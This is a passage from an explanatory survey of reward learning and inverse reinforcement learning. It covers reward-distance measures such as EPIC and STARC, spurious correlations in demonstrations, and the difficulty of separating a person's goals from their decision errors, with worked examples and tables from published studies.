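The place and button rewards from the two-cell example show why the choice of transitions matters. With equal probabilities for both cells and both buttons, the adjusted place reward is 0.45 for moving to the right cell and −0.45 for moving to the left. The adjusted button reward is 0.45 for pressing the right button and −0.45 for pressing the left. The distance is therefore:

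| Transitions compared | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiring | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped wiring | −1 | 1 |
| Equal mixture of both | 0 | 0.71 |

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward, if the transitions used to compare the rewards cover what the resulting policies do. To test this condition, they designed a reward called Mirage, which equals the true maze reward except near one rarely visited state, where it is higher than at the real goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on the expert's runs and 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random runs. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4.

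Tien and colleagues found a similar effect when they made some preference answers noisy. The reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than one learned from clean answers on the reward-learning data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states visited during policy training (0.164 against 0.130).

EPIC can also evaluate a learned reward on transitions unlike those in the reward's training data, including impossible ones, where the reward may be inaccurate. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced DARD, a distance that uses the environment's transition probabilities to reduce this problem.

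*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances between reward functions in a particular environment. Computing one means removing the effects of potential shaping and S′-redistribution, scaling the rewards to a standard size and measuring the remaining difference. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For the place and button rewards, it is zero with the original wiring and as large as possible after the swap.

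Let d be the STARC distance between the true reward and a learned reward. If an agent switches to a policy that the learned reward scores at least as high, its loss in true value is at most

U · d · (value of the best policy − value of the worst policy)

where U is a constant. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. In random environments with 49,152 pairs of rewards, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

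STARC requires the transition probabilities or samples from them, and distances estimated from samples can be far from their true values. In a continuous control task, the estimated distance was 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 between opposite rewards.

We can't compute any of these distances for a human expert whose true reward is unknown. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since the correct reward is more likely to be in a large cluster of similar rewards. But rewards learned from demonstrations at the same desk could all be similar because they depend on the mat rather than the expert's goal.

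### Adding varied demonstrations

Breaking the correlation in a few cases can be enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the error. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In the maze, however, the agents kept heading for the top right corner until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

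*CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common against a white background, and the trained robot often pulled horizontally against white even when this made the upper book fall. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 44% to 84% after researchers identified the demonstrations that caused failures and rebalanced the dataset. However, this robot copied actions rather than learning a reward function, and the researchers needed test runs to find the harmful demonstrations.

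Varying only the starting conditions can also help. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use such variation to find features that do not influence the expert, then hide these from the learner. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a feature that does influence the expert. They applied it to imitation learning in two simple control tasks.

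These methods require someone to vary the right thing. If a designer moves the laptop and mat together 100 times, their positions vary, but the effect of one still can't be separated from the effect of the other.

### Asking people what is irrelevant

A person who knows that the mat is irrelevant can say so. Tien and colleagues simulated such advice by removing irrelevant inputs from their reward networks. In the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of inputs removed. Performance did not improve in the feeding task, where the learned reward depended in the wrong way on a relevant feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Labelling features as relevant or irrelevant cannot correct this kind of error.

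People can also indicate what matters while they demonstrate. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people attached markers to relevant objects and explained their actions in words. In one task, a bowl always stood next to the coffee cup, so robots trained with existing methods could learn to look for the bowl and then fail when it was gone. Robots trained with the markers and explanations performed better than the alternatives, especially in new situations. They also did better in a user study where people spent equal time teaching with each method. *GABRIL* (2025) uses a person's gaze for a similar purpose. Both methods train a policy to copy actions, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward learning. Masked IRL applies the same idea to rewards, using masks produced by language models.

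### Choosing questions that separate the explanations

A learner can also ask for information that would distinguish between its remaining explanations. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to imitate the expert from many different subsets of the input. They then asked the expert what to do in the states where the resulting policies disagreed most, and kept the subset whose policy best predicted the answers. In the two control tasks, this identified the true causes with far fewer questions than a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert for correct actions.

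The questions did not help in the Atari games. It worked better to choose the subset by its score, but this requires access to the true reward. The method also relies on separate inputs for separate causes, and it did worse when the researchers mixed the inputs.

The evidence is weaker for rewards. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid tasks with spurious features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful runs end with the agent standing still at the goal, so the learned reward may be for calm water rather than for reaching the goal.

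Their method chooses the runs that would tell it most about the reward and sorts them into a complete ranking. These are some of the average true rewards over five repetitions:

| Task | Standard comparisons | Most informative pairs | Their ranking method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 12.9 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Grid with lava | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Fetching a key | 10.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 |

The ranking method had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but the statistical evidence for its advantage was modest. Simply choosing the most informative pairs was often no better than the standard method.

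Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons during training. They repeatedly trained a policy, added ten of its runs to the data and updated the reward. After 50 rounds, the reward still predicted comparisons well and still led to poor behaviour.

A question can only help if the competing rewards predict different answers to it. On the original desk, the laptop and mat rewards rank every route identically, so no comparison between routes can distinguish them. The robot would have to ask about a desk where the laptop and the mat are apart, or invite the person to move one of them, as in Ngui and colleagues' scene edits.

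## Separating what the expert wants from how the expert decides

To infer a reward from actions, a learner needs a behavioural model, a rule that connects a person's reward to their actions. The learners in earlier sections mostly assumed that the expert was optimal or soft-optimal. If the expert errs in other ways, a learner can still infer the wrong reward even with the right features and varied demonstrations, because it interprets the expert's mistakes as preferences.

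### Three explanations for a lost rook

Suppose a chess player can choose between a safe move, which wins 60% of the time, and a loose move, which lets the opponent's bishop take a rook and wins 20% of the time. The player makes the loose move. Each of these pairs of a reward and a behavioural model can explain it:

| Explanation | Reward | How the player decides | Value of safe and loose moves to the player | Chance of the loose move |
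|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted feature | 1 for winning, 0.5 for giving away the rook | Picks the best move | 0.6 and 0.7 | 100% |
| False belief | 1 for winning | Picks the best move, but overlooks the bishop and expects the loose move to win 70% of the time | 0.6 and 0.7 | 100% |
| Slip | 1 for winning | Soft-optimal with a temperature of 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 27% |

A parent who plays a weak chess move against a child might be trying to give the child a chance. The parent's reward would then include a feature that isn't on the list, and a helpful chess program would suggest more moves like it. If the player overlooked a bishop or made a slip, the program should give a warning instead.

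If the player makes the same move in five games, a slip becomes an unlikely explanation, because the probability of five slips in a row is about 0.1%. But generosity and a false belief would each still fully explain the moves. Pointing out the bishop would help distinguish them, because a player who had overlooked it would now protect the rook. Even if the player did protect it, a contrived reward would also fit, such as one for giving away the rook only when nobody has mentioned the bishop.

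### Why behaviour and simplicity do not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that alternatives like these always exist. Their argument has five steps:

1. A person has a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and limitations, and the person's behaviour is π = p(R).
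2. The learner observes only π. Suppose it already knows π perfectly, so that further observations cannot help.
3. For any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner with p(R) = π, namely the one that produces π whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
4. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit π.
5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex, so a preference for simplicity does not select it.

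To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program that contains p and R can compute π by applying one to the other, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. These pairs are only slightly longer than π:

| Planner | Reward | Meaning for the chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |
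| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | Wants to make exactly these moves |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | Dislikes exactly these moves but always makes them |

Every reasonable pair of reward and planner has a counterpart in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner flips it back. A player who tries to win makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but goes about it in exactly the wrong way. Written as programs, the two pairs have similar lengths. A preference for simplicity might slightly favour one of them, but no data would increase the margin.

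The fifth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They argue that a reasonable pair has to specify a great many biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. People disagree about which choices are rational, so any pair reflects the views of whoever chose it. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the reasonable pair is a single symbol. But the mirror-image problem doesn't depend on the conjecture.

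In the two-cell example, observing the expert in more environments could distinguish the place reward from the button reward because the learner knew how the expert made decisions. Without that knowledge, more environments may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. They note that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so people must already share some such assumptions.

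### Why better predictions do not reveal mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this "easy" problem wide open.

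Christiano calls the model of the player's errors "the main affair" because IRL needs it to improve on imitation. A perfect model of the chess player loses the rook whenever the player would. To play better, a program has to identify which moves were mistakes, and it gets this information from the error model. Predictive accuracy can't guide the choice of error model, because two models can predict the same moves but classify different ones as mistakes.

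Writing an error model by hand may be no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Most existing error models add random noise to a rational agent, but Christiano points out that human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. He thinks that if there is a principled answer to what the brain optimises, it is most likely something like reproductive success, which a helpful machine should not adopt as its goal.

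Christiano accepts that IRL works in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another. The route-preference model for Google Maps is an example, and Rawat and Rust report that it improved route quality by 16–24%. Christiano doubts that IRL would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Learning how a person plans

One approach is to study people's mistakes where their goals are known. We can fairly safely assume that a chess player in a tournament wants to win, so their losses show what they tend to overlook. A learner can then allow for this tendency in games where the player's goal is less clear.

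*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested this approach. Its example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Under a soft-optimal model, we cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If we model the student as overvaluing the near future, we might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

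Their method has two steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict the person's policy in tasks where the reward is known. The network contains an approximate planning procedure with adjustable parts, so it can learn the person's biases.
2. Keep the network fixed and give it a new task with an unknown reward. Adjust the reward until the predicted policy matches the person's.

This requires the person to plan the same way in both sets of tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people's biases may vary with the kind of task. If no rewards are known, the method assumes that the person is close to optimal and learns the planner and the rewards together.

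Assuming that the person acts near-optimally rules out the negated reward, under which they would be doing as badly as possible, but it still allows a reward for whatever action the person takes. The learner therefore also has to restrict the reward, for example by letting it depend only on a given list of features.

The experiments used simulated people in small navigation tasks, with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the planner gave better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the harm from this inaccuracy was much larger than the benefit of learning the planner, even when some rewards were known. Shah and colleagues recommended combining data with what is already known about human biases. Better planning networks could make the benefit outweigh the harm, but learning the planner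 would still require assumptions about these biases.

### Specifying the biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, specified biases by changing parts of the equation for the value of a state:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) (R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′))

Replacing the maximum with a soft choice produces random mistakes, lowering γ produces short-sightedness, and changing the transition probabilities produces false beliefs. For example, people often overestimate their control over events. To model this, Chan and colleagues raise each probability to a power n and rescale the results to add up to 1. With n = 3, someone whose action has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure believes it will succeed 98% of the time.

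In 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards, Chan and colleagues measured how much probability a learner gave to the true reward after observing a person for 30 steps. When the learner knew the person's bias, it usually did better observing someone with some degree of bias than someone perfectly rational. The only exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

In one driving example, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not they prefer high speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, while one who prefers to go slowly stays in lane, so the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals the preference.

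Chan and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated people because the true rewards of real people are unknown. When the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. Knowing the type of bias, but only roughly how strong it was, still gave better results than the noisy model. The experiments show that a good behavioural model helps, but they do not show how to find one from behaviour.

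### Beliefs and preferences can trade off

In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, people maximise expected reward according to their beliefs about what their actions will cause. Their choices therefore reflect both. Suppose the person demonstrating to the coffee robot takes the detour, and the robot infers a penalty of 0.8 for each step above the laptop and 0.2 for each step of delay. The penalty of 0.8 could come from either of these:

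| Believed chance of a spill per step | Cost of a spill | Expected cost per step | Expected cost if the true chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 80 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the person overestimated the risk, the robot should take the direct route, which is then worth −0.61 compared with −0.82 for the detour. If the person was right, the robot should take the detour. Repeating the demonstration would not show which is true, but it might help to ask the person how likely they think a spill is.

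### Experts who are known to be imperfect

A learner may need to know only how badly an expert performs, not why. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best policy. For demonstrator k, the learner keeps every reward r that satisfies

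max_d r·d − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ

Here dₖ lists how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, the maximum covers all policies, and εₖ is the stated limit. The rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. The learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit.

Suppose three routes have true rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a demonstrator takes the route worth 0.3. This route falls short of the best one by 0.2, so a limit of 0.2 on the shortfall keeps the true reward function as a candidate. A limit of 0.1 would wrongly exclude it, and a limit of 1 would exclude no candidates.

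If all the limits are correct, adding a demonstrator can only narrow the set. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error as the largest amount by which the truly optimal policy could fall short of the best possible performance under any reward still in the set. For any mixture of the demonstrators, this error is at most the distance between the mixture's behaviour and optimal behaviour, plus the mixture's average limit.

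They also prove that the error can be small when no demonstrator is nearly optimal, if every seriously wrong reward would make at least one demonstrator exceed their limit. In some cases where the method works, maximum-entropy IRL and methods based on ranking the demonstrators remain wrong by a fixed amount. Tests in a grid world and in language-model training agreed with the theory.

A reward that is equal everywhere satisfies every limit, so the learner still needs a rule for choosing a useful reward from the set. Someone must also supply the limits, which requires some knowledge of the goal. A chess rating, for example, measures how well someone plays, assuming they want to win. The limits are therefore normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, although they require less than a full model of human error.

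### Which errors in the model are harmless

No behavioural model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give a formal definition. Let f be the behavioural model that the learner assumes and g the one that the expert follows. Each turns a reward into a policy. Let d be the STARC distance, scaled to run from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the reverse ranking). Then f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if:

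- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε
- whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε
- f can produce every policy that g can produce
- f and g are different

In the first condition, R₂ is the expert's true reward and R₁ is a reward the learner might infer from the resulting behaviour. The second condition requires the learner to do equally well when its model is correct.

Together with Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2024 results show which errors are harmless when the learner may infer any reward:

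| Assumed expert | Error in the model | What the learner is guaranteed to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy | Wrong temperature | The ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann-rational | The expert takes the best actions most often and never rules any out, but follows a different formula | Which policies are optimal |
| Optimal | Any error | Neither |
| Any of these | Wrong discount factor or transition probabilities | Neither |

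Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor or transition model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. However small the error in either, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be 0.5 or more, and 0.5 is typical of two unrelated rewards. In 2023, they had presumed that the inferred reward would be nearly correct.

They illustrate this with a grid that may be slippery. Suppose the expert falsely believes that choosing "right" leads to a straight step right or either diagonal step right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. The floor is actually dry, so every move goes straight. These two rewards would produce the same behaviour:

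| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

The expert expects to earn 1 on average by choosing "right" under either reward, so it favours "right". A learner that assumes the expert knows the floor is dry infers that the expert is rewarded for going right. If the expert has reward B, the opposite is true, because each step right on the dry floor loses 1 and each step left earns 1.

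Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. If a soft-optimal expert with a temperature of 1 gains 0.001 more from going right, it goes right 50.025% of the time. If it gains 0.001 more from going left, this falls to 49.975%. An estimation error of 0.05 percentage points would lead a learner to maximise the wrong reward. The expert in this example has almost no preference, but Skalse and Abate prove that requiring all rewards to have a certain size does not remove the problem. The remaining rewards can still include a lot of potential shaping, which makes them bigger without affecting behaviour.

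### What a feature list changes

A feature list rules out some of these misleading rewards. If the grid learner's features described only the direction chosen, and not where the step led, the learner could not express reward B. An expert with reward A would then behave the same way on both floors, and the false belief would do no harm.

Skalse and Abate show in an appendix that every error that is harmless for all rewards stays harmless when the learner considers only some of them. An error that is harmful in general can become harmless if the restriction removes every pair of rewards that would cause confusion. For example, two different rewards that depend only on the state and action cannot differ by S′-redistribution alone. A short feature list may also avoid the problem with small errors in the policy, because the proof of that problem applies only if the set of rewards contains every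 reward of a certain size.

These benefits are limited. For a Boltzmann-rational model to rank all policies correctly despite wrong transition probabilities, each reward on the list must produce behaviour that a different temperature could also explain. Skalse and Abate conclude that having the list changes little overall. Like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, theirs fails if the features cannot express the true reward. A learner with an incomplete list therefore cannot rely on it to make up for a poor behavioural model.

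### Whether the learner needs the true goal

A learner that only has to imitate the expert in an unchanged setting does not need to know the expert's true goal. A chess program can predict a player's every move even if it wrongly models the player as trying to lose and being bad at it. Skalse and Abate accept that a reward used for imitation need not match the expert's intentions if it helps the learner copy the expert. The argument for aiming only for imitation is that it avoids most of the difficult assumptions about human error.

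The argument for going further is that many uses of IRL involve settings without demonstrations. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little over time, so past data cannot directly show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what car buyers want and then simulated other taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could benefit most Danes, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. They note that a model of behaviour that leaves out preferences can also make some of these predictions where past policies have varied enough.

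If car buyers underestimate what they will spend on petrol, we have to include that error when predicting their purchases but correct for it when judging what is good for them. A model that reverses both the buyers' goals and the way they pursue them would predict the same purchases as the correct model under every tax, but it would count every benefit to the buyers as a harm. Improving on an expert's decisions, or learning what people value, therefore requires correctly separating goals from mistakes as well as predicting behaviour accurately.
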